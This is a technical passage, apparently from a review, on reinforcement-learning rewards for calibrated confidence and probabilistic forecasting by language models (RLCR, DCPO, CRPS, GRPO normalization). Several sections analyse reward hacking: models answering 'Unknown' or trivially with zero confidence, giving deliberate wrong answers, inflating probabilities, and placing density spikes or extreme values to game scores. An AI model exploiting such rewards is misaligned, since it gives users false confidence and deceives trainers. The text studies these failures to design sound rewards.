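The expected reward for an honestly rated answer changes with p at the rate λ + S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), so the bonus λ must be at least S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) to keep the reward from falling as p rises. For the Brier reward, S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log reward, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough. If the model can only state whole percentages from 1 to 99, a bonus of 4.6 is enough.

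Tan and colleagues extend the theorem to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. If the rule is proper, the only remaining condition is that, at almost zero confidence, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. They also connect these rewards to a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Suppose that t is random, with density 2(1 − t), and that the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t. Its average score is then 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which equals the sum of the correctness and Brier rewards.

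### What trained models did

Damani and colleagues call training on this sum RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained on correctness alone, then got a confidence either by asking the model for one or by fitting a second model to predict whether the answer was right.

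| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Math accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness, then a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The second model performed about as well overall and was better at distinguishing right from wrong answers in mathematics, but using it requires training and running two large models. On six other datasets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. The reward mattered more than the prompt. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

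Damani and colleagues also continued training the correctness-trained model with the Brier reward alone. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell from 63 percent to zero and its expected calibration error was zero.

Early evidence on correctness plus log score was mixed. Damani and colleagues found that in a small prediction task where the best guess was usually very uncertain, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA, it kept an accuracy of 59.5 percent, and they saw no sign of deliberate wrong answers. That test may have hidden the effect because its questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, and the reward most favors deliberate wrong answers when evidence is missing.

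Tan and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, which makes the effect clear. The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and on the easy part of DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. When the model's chance of being right is below the threshold in the second column, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a higher expected reward.

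| Reward | Threshold | HotpotQA easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | None | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Brier only | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + Brier | None | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 50% | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log | 65% | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 1.3% | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 |

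Doubling the Brier term reduced the number of right answers by 16 percent on easy questions and 54 percent on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. The thresholds do not predict how much accuracy falls. On the hard part of another mathematics set, the correctness-only model was right 32 percent of the time, and the log reward lowered accuracy only to 27 percent. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model learns to give up.

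### Weak rewards on hard questions

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on their roughly 52,000 forecasting questions about the news: accuracy, what they call the Brier score, and the sum of the two. Their Brier score already includes the bonus for a right answer, so it is the same as the RLCR reward, and adding accuracy to it counts correctness twice.

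On a validation set of 207 questions, training on accuracy alone led to negative Brier scores, worse than stating zero confidence every time. Training on the Brier score alone improved both accuracy and the Brier score. Training on their sum gave the same Brier score with higher accuracy. It also reduced the "Unknown" answers mentioned earlier, which came from the model trained on the Brier score alone, from about 40 percent of samples to 4 percent.

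Under the RLCR reward, "Unknown" is never worth more than an honestly rated guess, so this is not the dishonest incentive described above. But a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns only 0.0025 more on average. For a given confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is 0.1 at 5 percent confidence and nothing at zero. A model that has learned to state zero confidence therefore gets no signal about which answers are right. Counting correctness twice in the reward raises the difference to 1 + 2q. The best confidence to state is still p, because the extra bonus doesn't depend on q.

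The comparison used one small validation set, but the explanation follows from the formula and matters most where forecasting is hard. In a separate comparison of training data, training on 20,000 free-form questions raised the accuracy of the same starting model from 19.3 to 22.4 percent and its Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 22.4 percent confidence would score 0.050, so the trained model's stated confidence partly separated its better guesses from its worse ones.

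The final system used the sum for free-form questions and the ordinary Brier reward for about 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model many times its size, but GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training made answers to related questions somewhat more consistent overall, but contradictions between a statement and its negation became 46 percent larger on one measure.

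Free-form answers need a grader, and Chandak and colleagues used a small language model during training. They found such grading at least 95 percent accurate. The forecasting model learns to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader rejects 5 percent of correct answers and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 14 percent confidence in an answer that has a 10 percent chance of being correct.

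### Normalizing a summed reward

Chandak, Damani, Tan and their colleagues all leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The division would undo much of the bonus's effect.

If every rollout in a group gives the same answer, either all of them get the bonus or none do, so subtracting the group average removes the bonus. Only the Brier reward is left, and dividing it by the standard deviation pushes the confidence toward 0 or 1, just as on a yes-or-no question.

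Suppose half of the group gives an answer that has a 40 percent chance of being right and states 40 percent confidence, while the other half says "Unknown" at zero confidence. The answer earns 0.64 if it is right and −0.16 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.16, while "Unknown" earns 0. Training without the division therefore favors the answer. With the division, the answer's advantage is +1 in 40 percent of cases and −1 in the other 60 percent, for an average of −0.2, so training favors "Unknown". In any group made up of these two responses, the average advantage of the answer has the sign of 2p − 1, where p is its chance of being right, so the division restores the 50 percent threshold. A larger bonus doesn't help, because a wrong answer still scores below "Unknown".

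### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Another solution is to stop the confidence reward from influencing the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model rate an answer that it has already generated. Since the answer is fixed, p is too, and the expected value of the plain log reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p. Damani and colleagues tried something similar with a model already trained for correctness, applying the Brier reward only to the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent, but the confidence was less useful than RLCR's, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69. They suspect that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and to state confidence together helps.

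In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train the answer and the confidence at the same time but with separate advantages. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), computes the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens from correctness, and the advantage for the tokens that state the confidence from the confidence reward. It normalizes each by its own mean and standard deviation. Because correctness alone determines the answer's advantage, answering "Unknown" can no longer score higher than a real attempt.

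They justify the separation with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Suppose half of the responses are right with a stated confidence of 90 percent, and the other half are wrong with a stated confidence of 80 percent. Average confidence is 85 percent, but accuracy is only 50 percent. If each response keeps its stated confidence, the model can lower the average only by producing more of the wrong responses, which lowers accuracy. The proof assumes that confidence and correctness are positively correlated, as in this example, and that the calibration objective compares average confidence with average accuracy.

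RLCR scores each response against its own result, so the proof doesn't cover it. In this example, its Brier term gives the right responses −0.01 and the wrong ones −0.64, which favors the right ones. On hard questions, there is a related conflict between the Brier term and the correctness bonus. As p rises, the expected reward for an answer whose stated confidence is p changes at a rate of 1 from the bonus and 2p − 1 from the Brier term. When p is below 0.5, the Brier term's rate is negative and cancels part of the bonus's rate, but the total, 2p, is still positive for any p above zero.

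Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and averaged the results over five sets of problems:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate training | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's gain over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. RLCR's accuracy is within a point of that of the correctness-only model that also had to state its confidence, so the calibration reward may explain little of the gap to 60 percent. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR's confidences collapsed toward the extremes, while Damani and colleagues found them spread over the whole range. If Ma and colleagues' comparison kept the division by the standard deviation that appears in their formula for GRPO, that division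 would account for the collapse.

DCPO's own confidence reward is the negative absolute error, which Tan and colleagues point out is not proper. The error is measured against a target that mixes the answer's own correctness with the share of the group that was right. With equal weights and a group that is 60 percent right, the target is 80 percent for a right answer and 30 percent for a wrong one. Expected absolute error is lowest when the stated confidence equals the more likely of these two targets, so the best statement is 80 percent for an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right and 30 percent for one with a 40 percent chance. With squared error, the best statements would be 65 and 50 percent.

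Using the group's accuracy is meant to reduce noise, and it does in mathematics, where rollouts succeed or fail separately. In forecasting, rollouts that name the same person are all right or all wrong together, so if the whole group agrees, its accuracy is 0 or 1 and averaging removes no noise. Separate advantages, with a Brier reward for the confidence and no division, would avoid both problems, but the published tests of DCPO cover only mathematics and programming.

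One can also estimate the chance that an answer is right from the model's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this by applying small classifiers to an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, using the questions of Chandak and colleagues. The classifiers were substantially better calibrated than the forecaster's stated confidence. The activations therefore contained information about whether the forecaster was likely to be right that was missing from its stated confidence.

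## Forecasts over several options, numbers and whole distributions

When the possible answers form a short fixed list, the model doesn't have to choose one and can state a probability for each. Write q_k for the probability it reports for option k, p_k for the true probability, and y for the option that happens. The log reward is ln q_y. The Brier reward sums the squared errors over all options:

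−(1 − q_y)² − Σ_{k≠y} q_k².

Ye and colleagues show that its expected value is Σ_k (q_k − p_k)² below the maximum, so only the true probabilities reach it.

Some lists have a natural order, such as low, middle and high inflation. The ranked probability score uses that order. It adds up the probabilities from the lowest option, Q_k = q_1 + … + q_k, and gives the reward

−Σ_k (Q_k − 1{y ≤ k})²,

where 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the outcome is option k or lower and 0 otherwise, and the sum leaves out the last option. Each term is a Brier reward for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will be option k or lower, so the sum is strictly proper.

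Suppose inflation turns out low, and compare three reports that all gave this outcome 50 percent:

| Low, middle, high | Log | Brier | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.693 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.375 | −0.313 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The log reward depends only on the probability given to the option that happened, so it is the same for all three reports. The Brier reward is highest for the report that splits the other 50 percent evenly. The ranked probability score is best for the first report, where all the misplaced probability is next to the right answer.

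It may seem arbitrary that the Brier reward cares how a model divides probability between two options that didn't happen. But the preference averages out. If the true probabilities are 50, 50 and 0 percent, the second report beats the first by 0.125 when inflation is low and loses by 0.375 when it is in the middle, for an average loss of 0.125. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation can shift the target here too, as the three-option example earlier showed.)

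### Probabilities that do not add up

A model that writes its probabilities as text may give numbers that don't add up to 100 percent, such as 60, 30 and 30. Many programs divide each number by the total, which turns these into 50, 25 and 25. The expected reward is still highest when the rescaled numbers equal the true probabilities, but both sets of numbers earn the same reward, so it doesn't train the model to write numbers that add up to 100. A user who reads the raw text may then see 60 percent when the reward was based on 50.

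Whether rescaling is necessary depends on the scoring rule. Without it, a model can earn the log reward's maximum of 0 on every question by giving every option 100 percent. If a program accepts totals up to 1.05 without rescaling, inflating every probability by 5 percent raises the log reward by 0.049 on every question, which is more than twice what a model loses on average by saying 60 percent when the true probability is 70 percent. The Brier reward needs no rescaling, because it is a sum of separate yes-or-no scores and the best number to report for each option is that option's probability. The spherical reward, q_y divided by √(Σ_k q_k²), doesn't change when all the numbers are multiplied by the same factor, so rescaling has no effect on it.

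The alternative is to penalize a forecast whose probabilities don't sum to 1 like any other unreadable answer. Training then favors correct totals, but wastes some rollouts early on.

### What a single number reveals

Other questions ask for a quantity, such as next month's inflation rate. The simplest approach is to have the model state one number a and penalize its distance from the outcome y. If the outcome has mean μ, the expected squared-error reward is

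−(a − μ)² − Var(y),

which is highest at a = μ whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Under absolute error, the expected reward changes with a at the rate 1 − 2P(a), where P(a) is the probability that the outcome is a or less. It rises until half of the probability lies below a, so the best number is the median.

A lawsuit might have a 60 percent chance of costing a company nothing, a 30 percent chance of costing it 10 million dollars, and a 10 percent chance of costing it 100 million. The mean is 13 million and the median is zero, but an insurer couldn't learn from either number that there is a one in ten chance of losing 100 million. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. On a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the mean is the probability of a yes and the median is the more likely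 answer, so squared error is proper there and absolute error is not.

Sampling many rollouts does not recover the missing distribution if each is scored this way. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, restate the standard proof that any variation around the mean lowers the expected squared-error reward, so the best policy gives the same number every time. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to make forecasts with small point errors. Its method also samples extra rollouts and favors those with high rewards. Selecting rollouts after the outcome is known may shift the target when outcomes are uncertain, for much the same reason that GRPO's division does.

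### Quantiles, intervals and the CRPS

A quantile is a number that the outcome has a given probability τ of not exceeding, so the 90 percent quantile is one that the outcome exceeds one time in ten. The pinball loss draws out any quantile. For a stated quantile a it is

- τ(y − a) if the outcome is above a
- (1 − τ)(a − y) if the outcome is below a.

The expected loss changes with a at the rate P(a) − τ, so it is lowest where P(a) = τ. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error. *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks* (2026) interprets the loss in terms of capacity planning, where an operator who loses c_u for each unit of shortage and c_o for each unit of surplus should plan for the quantile at level c_u/(c_u + c_o). If c_u is nine times c_o, that is the 90 percent quantile.

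Two quantiles make an interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, is the loss

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval).

With α = 0.2, an interval from 2.6 to 3.4 percent has a loss of 0.8 if inflation falls inside it and 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 if inflation is 3.6 percent. Raising the upper end by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the loss for width, but reduces the penalty for missing by 1 when the outcome is well above the interval. This lowers the expected loss as long as the chance of an outcome above the interval exceeds 10 percent. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α. A reward based only on whether the interval contains the outcome would teach the model to give intervals wide enough to contain any outcome.

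To score the whole distribution, let F(x) be the reported probability that the outcome is x or less. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the loss

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

It extends the ranked probability score to every possible threshold x, and it also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. For distributions with a finite mean, it is strictly proper. It can also be written in terms of random draws X and X′ from the forecast:

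CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. The second term rewards spread. Without it, a forecaster would score best by putting every draw at the median. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

The log score has a counterpart too, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gives to the outcome. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with z = (y − μ)/σ, the two rewards are

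- log density: −ln(σ√(2π)) − z²/2
- negative CRPS: −σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If the outcome lands three standard deviations out, the CRPS is 2.44σ, compared with 0.23σ for an outcome exactly at the mean. The log density is 4.5 lower than at the mean, and at six standard deviations it is 18 lower, because this penalty grows with the square of the distance while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it.

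Two inflation forecasts could both be centered on 3.0 percent, one with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the other with 0.6. Inflation of 3.6 percent would then be three standard deviations above the center of the first forecast and one above the center of the second.

| Standard deviation | Negative CRPS at 3.0 | At 3.6 | Log density at 3.0 | At 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.047 | −0.487 | 0.69 | −3.81 |
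| 0.6 | −0.140 | −0.361 | −0.41 | −0.91 |

At an outcome of 3.6 percent, the narrow forecast scores 0.13 worse than the wide one under the CRPS and 2.90 worse under the log density. The CRPS difference never exceeds 0.23, however extreme the outcome, while the log-density difference has no limit. Choosing between the CRPS and the log density is therefore much like choosing between the Brier and log rewards.

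A density can also be arbitrarily high, which a forecaster can exploit when outcomes are rounded. Official inflation figures, for example, are rounded to a tenth of a point. A forecaster that can combine several distributions could put some probability in extremely narrow spikes at exactly 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and get an enormous log density whenever one of them is right. Scoring the probability of the whole rounding interval, such as 2.95 to 3.05 for a reported 3.0, prevents this.

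### Ways to state a distribution

A language model can write a distribution in several forms, and the form decides the score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* pairs full distributions with the CRPS and quantiles with the pinball loss, and the rest follow from the definitions above:

| The model writes | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for ordered bins | Ranked probability score, or log score |
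| Several quantiles | Sum of pinball losses |
| An interval | Interval score |
| A mean and a spread | CRPS of the normal distribution, or log density |
| One number per rollout | CRPS estimated from the group |

Bins can describe a distribution with two peaks, but no detail finer than the bin width. Quantiles need no fixed range, but the model may write them in the wrong order, with the 80 percent quantile below the 70 percent quantile. Putting such a pair in order always lowers its total pinball loss, by the difference in level times the difference in value. Scoring the quantiles as written therefore penalizes the mistake, and sorting them first removes that penalty.

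Giving only a mean and a spread is the shortest way to forecast a distribution, and the most restrictive. If a central bank is equally likely to raise or cut its rate by half a point, no normal distribution fits. The best-scoring normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 points under the log density and 0.60 points under the CRPS.

In the last form, the distribution exists only across rollouts, so a user must sample many times to see it. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) avoids this by training a small predictor on the model's internal activations with the pinball loss. The training labels are the model's own sampled numbers, so the predictor learns to predict the model's answers, not real outcomes.

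### Estimating the CRPS from a few samples

Suppose each of G rollouts states one number x_i. The obvious estimate of the CRPS replaces both averages with averages over the sample:

(1/G) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2G²)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|.

This estimate is biased because the double sum includes G pairs that compare a number with itself, and their distance is zero. Park and colleagues show that the credit for spread is therefore only (G − 1)/G of what it should be. Dividing by 2G(G − 1) instead of 2G² corrects the bias. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) evaluates forecasts with the corrected form.

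One can work out what the bias does to a policy that maximizes the uncorrected reward. At each threshold x, the policy chooses F(x) to balance distance against a reduced credit for spread, and the solution is

F(x) = (P(x) − 1/(2G)) / (1 − 1/G),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the true distribution with a share of 1/(2G) cut off at each end. With twelve rollouts, the policy never samples from the lowest or highest 4.2 percent of outcomes, and its 90 percent intervals contain the outcome 82.5 percent of the time. With two rollouts it samples only from the middle half, and the same intervals contain the outcome 45 percent of the time.

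The correction applies only to numbers drawn independently. When one response lists two numbers, the model can choose them together. The corrected CRPS for two numbers is the distance from the outcome to the interval between them, so a model that writes minus a billion and plus a billion gets a perfect score every time. The uncorrected form is right for a list in a single response because it is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each listed number equal probability.

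### Units and safe rescaling

The CRPS, the pinball loss and the interval score are all measured in the units of the quantity being forecast. A typical error might be 0.2 for an inflation rate in percentage points and 50 for monthly job growth in thousands, so in a batch that mixes the two, the job figures supply nearly all of the training signal. The log density doesn't have this problem, because changing units adds the same constant to every rollout's log density, and subtracting the group average removes it.

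GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation lets Park and colleagues use one reward across datasets with very different units, but the divisor again depends on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a large group of rollouts is spread in the same way. If each rollout earns its contribution to the group's CRPS reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is four times as large when the outcome is at either end as when it is in the middle. After the division, outcomes at the ends count a quarter as much as outcomes in the middle, so training pushes a correct distribution to become too narrow.

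Dividing the error by the outcome itself, as percentage errors do, is no safer. If a quantity is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 200, the best single forecast under absolute error is 100. Dividing by the outcome weights the three cases 4, 2 and 1, which lowers the best forecast to 50. If the CRPS is divided in the same way, the distribution with the best expected score gives the three values probabilities of 57, 29 and 14 percent instead of one third each.

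A divisor is safe if the trainer fixes it before the outcome is known, because it then affects only how much each question counts. It can be the spread of past values or the average error of a naive forecast on past data. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation for each domain before scoring, which is safe in training when both come from earlier data. Taking the logarithm of a positive quantity before computing the CRPS is also safe, since a distribution for the logarithm determines one for the quantity. However, if the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, taking the logarithm changes the target from the mean to the geometric mean.

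Dividing a forecast's score by a baseline's score on the same outcome is no safer than dividing it by the market's score. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark of numerical estimates by language models, reports each model's CRPS relative to a statistical baseline's. It averages the baseline's score over many quantities and samples, which is reasonable for evaluation.

### Training on ordered bins

Few studies have trained language models by reinforcement learning on scores for numerical distributions, and studies that use pinball or interval rewards are even harder to find. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the usual forecasting setup because each response states a full distribution. Its model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads code for a graphics processor and predicts how much faster it will run than a reference program by assigning probabilities to eight ordered ranges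 of speedup.

They compared three rewards. The first gave 1 if the most likely range was correct. The other two added to this either 1 minus a Brier loss or 1 minus a ranked probability loss, which they call CRPS, with each loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An unreadable answer scored 0, and no valid answer could score lower. The table shows the changes from the untrained model on 480 held-out programs. "Speedup recovered" is the speed of the fastest program found by testing only the model's top choices, as a percentage of the speed of the fastest program available.

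| Reward | Speedup recovered | ECE | Error in predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.9 | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correctness only | −1.3 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correctness + ranked probability | −1.1 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correctness + Brier | +2.1 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Only the Brier reward improved calibration much. The differences in speedup recovered were smaller than the untrained model's standard deviation between repeated samplings, which was 3.9 points. All three rewards made the predicted speedups less accurate.

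These results don't show that the ranked probability score is a poor reward. Khan and colleagues divide it by seven, the number of thresholds, so a model that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses only 0.14, compared with 1 under their Brier loss. The correctness bonus is 1 and may have outweighed this penalty, which would explain why the results resemble those for correctness alone. The ECE also checks only the probability of the most likely range, whereas a reward that takes account of order mainly affects the probabilities of the other ranges.

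### Training a group of rollouts as one distribution

Park and colleagues have each rollout state one number and treat the group as the forecast. Their distribution-aware reward, DAR, computes the negative CRPS of the whole group, computes it again without rollout i, and pays rollout i the difference. In their example, the true value is 5 and three rollouts say 3, 4 and 8. After subtracting the group average, the rewards are:

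| Prediction | Squared error | DAR | DAR with the corrected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.67 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 4 | +3.67 | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −4.33 | +0.08 | +0.67 |

The 8 is farthest from the true value, so squared error gives it the largest penalty. DAR gives it the same reward as the 4 because the 8 is the only prediction above the true value.

Park and colleagues prove that leaving out one rollout adds no bias to the policy gradient. But GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which depends on how spread out the rollouts are. A short calculation shows that, for a group of G rollouts, this reduces the credit for spread from (G − 1)/G to (G − 2)/(G − 1) of its correct size. With the twelve rollouts they use, the credit falls only from 92 to 91 percent, but with four it falls from 75 to 67 percent, and with two it disappears. Using the corrected CRPS would remove the bias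 for any group of three or more, because the expected average reward would then be zero for every policy.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on five datasets about program performance and molecules, and compared DAR to two alternatives, a squared-error reward and ordinary fine-tuning on the correct numbers. The table gives the CRPS on test data, scaled within each dataset. Lower scores are better.

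| Quantity | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of graphics code | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Memory use of programs | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Solubility | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

DAR beat the squared-error reward on every dataset. As the theory predicts, the squared-error policy's sampled memory forecasts barely varied. Their standard deviation was 0.002 bytes, compared with 303 for DAR and 2,070 for fine-tuning. DAR also had the lowest error when 32 samples were averaged into a single prediction.

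The comparison with fine-tuning is closer. Fine-tuning did better on running times, where DAR's forecasts were about a third as wide. Park and colleagues attribute DAR's worse result to a few hard cases, and DAR comes out slightly ahead without the worst 2 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation would also make forecasts too narrow, but they did not test DAR without that division. Their best calibration result, 90 percent intervals whose actual coverage is off by only 3 percentage points on average, came after a separate step that readjusted the width of every method's forecasts.

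These tasks differ from event forecasting because each question has a fixed answer. A molecule's solubility doesn't vary, so the spread of the rollouts reflects the model's uncertainty rather than randomness in the outcome, and the ideal forecast is a single correct number. Park and colleagues included an artificial task with random outcomes from a known distribution, but they reported only prediction error and rank correlation for it, so whether DAR recovers a true distribution is still untested. Their models answered without reasoning. In a trial on solubility, adding about 2,600 tokens of reasoning raised the error from 0.73 to 1.01.

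Outside reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) fine-tunes a weather model that predicts tokens representing the state of the atmosphere. The method draws two forecasts at a time and scores them with the corrected CRPS, which gives full credit for spread even with two samples. It passes gradients through the sampled tokens using an approximation that adds its own bias.

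A low CRPS may not require training on the CRPS. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) computes a model's distribution directly from its probabilities for each digit, with no rollouts. On an artificial task, ordinary training on the digits of the outcome, which amounts to training on the log score, reached a test CRPS of 0.2165. Training on the CRPS, estimated at two randomly chosen thresholds per example, reached 0.2197 with the same number of updates, a difference of only 1.5 percent. The direct computation only works with a model that answers in digits straight away, because it can't sum over all the reasoning that might come before them.

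## Simulations in which the true probability is known

In a simulation, the researcher sets each event's probability and a computer draws the outcome. The model still trains on outcomes alone, but the researcher can compare each forecast with the true probability. This is impossible for real events, because we only observe whether they happened. Tests on real questions can only compare forecasts with frequencies, which hides errors that cancel out. For example, if half of a model's 70 percent forecasts are for events with a 50 percent chance and the other half are for events with a 90 percent chance, the model looks perfectly calibrated, although each of these forecasts is off by 20 percentage points.

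Bereket and Leskovec built a very simple test of this kind. They created 10,000 questions, assigned each one at random to one of 20 categories, and gave each category a true rate of yes answers, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. In a category with a rate of 0.7, each question had a 70 percent chance of the answer yes. Their "language model" was a lookup table. For a given category it produced a single token, one of the 99 whole percentages from 1 to 99. It had one adjustable number for each pair of category and report, or 1,980 in all. They trained this table on the log reward with four methods, making either one update or ten clipped updates from each batch of rollouts:

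| Method | ECE, one update | ECE, ten updates | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75.1% |
| Unnormalized GRPO | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75.1% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.82 | 75.1% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.82 | 75.1% |

Standard GRPO ended up reporting 1 percent for categories with a true rate below one half and 99 percent for those above. The ECE of 0.239 confirms that the collapse was complete, because a model that reports only 1 or 99 percent has an ECE of 0.99 minus its accuracy, which here is 0.99 − 0.751. The collapsed policy also does badly on the reward that trained it. Its log score averages about −1.15, while answering 50 percent to every question would give −0.69.

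Accuracy doesn't show any of this, because all four methods put their reports on the correct side of 50 percent. The AUROC shows some of it, because a collapsed model gives only two different forecasts and so can't rank a category with a rate of 0.9 above one with a rate of 0.6. When true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the calculated AUROC is 0.83 for honest forecasts and 0.75 for collapsed ones, close to the measured values.

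The ECEs of the other three methods are suspiciously low. Each category has about 500 questions, so its observed share of yes answers typically differs from the true rate by one or two percentage points. Because of this chance variation, even a forecaster who knew the true rates would have an ECE of around 0.01 on 10,000 answers. A value of 0.002 suggests that the tables were fitted to the shares in the sample and evaluated on the same answers. If so, their reports were probably a point or two from the true rates, which is still a small error compared with standard GRPO's average of 24 points.

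### Ten updates from one batch

The runs with ten updates test whether clipping could favor overconfidence by cutting the rare, large downward pushes more than the frequent, small upward ones. Bereket and Leskovec used the common clipping limit of 0.2 and a very tight one of 0.001. If clipping had this effect, the tight limit should have produced a higher ECE, but the ECEs at the two limits agree to three decimals.

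Gao and colleagues found something similar in simulations with rewards that depend on the group. Clipped updates with up to eight passes over each batch ended close to the predicted solution, with absolute differences in probability summing to at most 0.074.

A lookup table is a mild test of clipping, though. With only 20 categories, any sizable batch contains both yes and no outcomes from the same category, and their gradients partly cancel before clipping applies. In a batch of real questions, each question usually has a single outcome, so there is no such cancellation within a question. The first of the ten updates is never clipped, because the policy has not yet changed, so a very tight limit may just discard most of the other nine.

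### The push at three stages of training

The collapse is consistent with the advantages that Bereket and Leskovec estimated for an event with a 70 percent chance. They used three fixed policies that resemble the start, middle and end of a training run. The first spreads its reports evenly, the second concentrates them near 0.7, and the third concentrates them near 1. With mean-centering alone, the estimates stayed close to the true advantages under all three policies. With division by the standard deviation as well, the tilted target under the log reward is 70 percent for the first policy, 82 percent for the second and 99 percent for the third.

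Two pairs of reports illustrate the reversal. The average log reward is 0.03 lower for a report of 80 percent than for the honest report of 70 percent, but under the middle policy the normalized advantage of the 80 percent report is 0.12 higher. The average log reward is 0.62 lower for a report of 99 percent than for one of 90 percent, but under the last policy the normalized advantage of the 99 percent report is 2.3 higher.

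Changing the method at that stage would not bring a quick recovery. The last policy outputs 70 percent about once in 60 million samples, so even an unbiased method would first have to lower the reports through 95, 90 and 85 percent.

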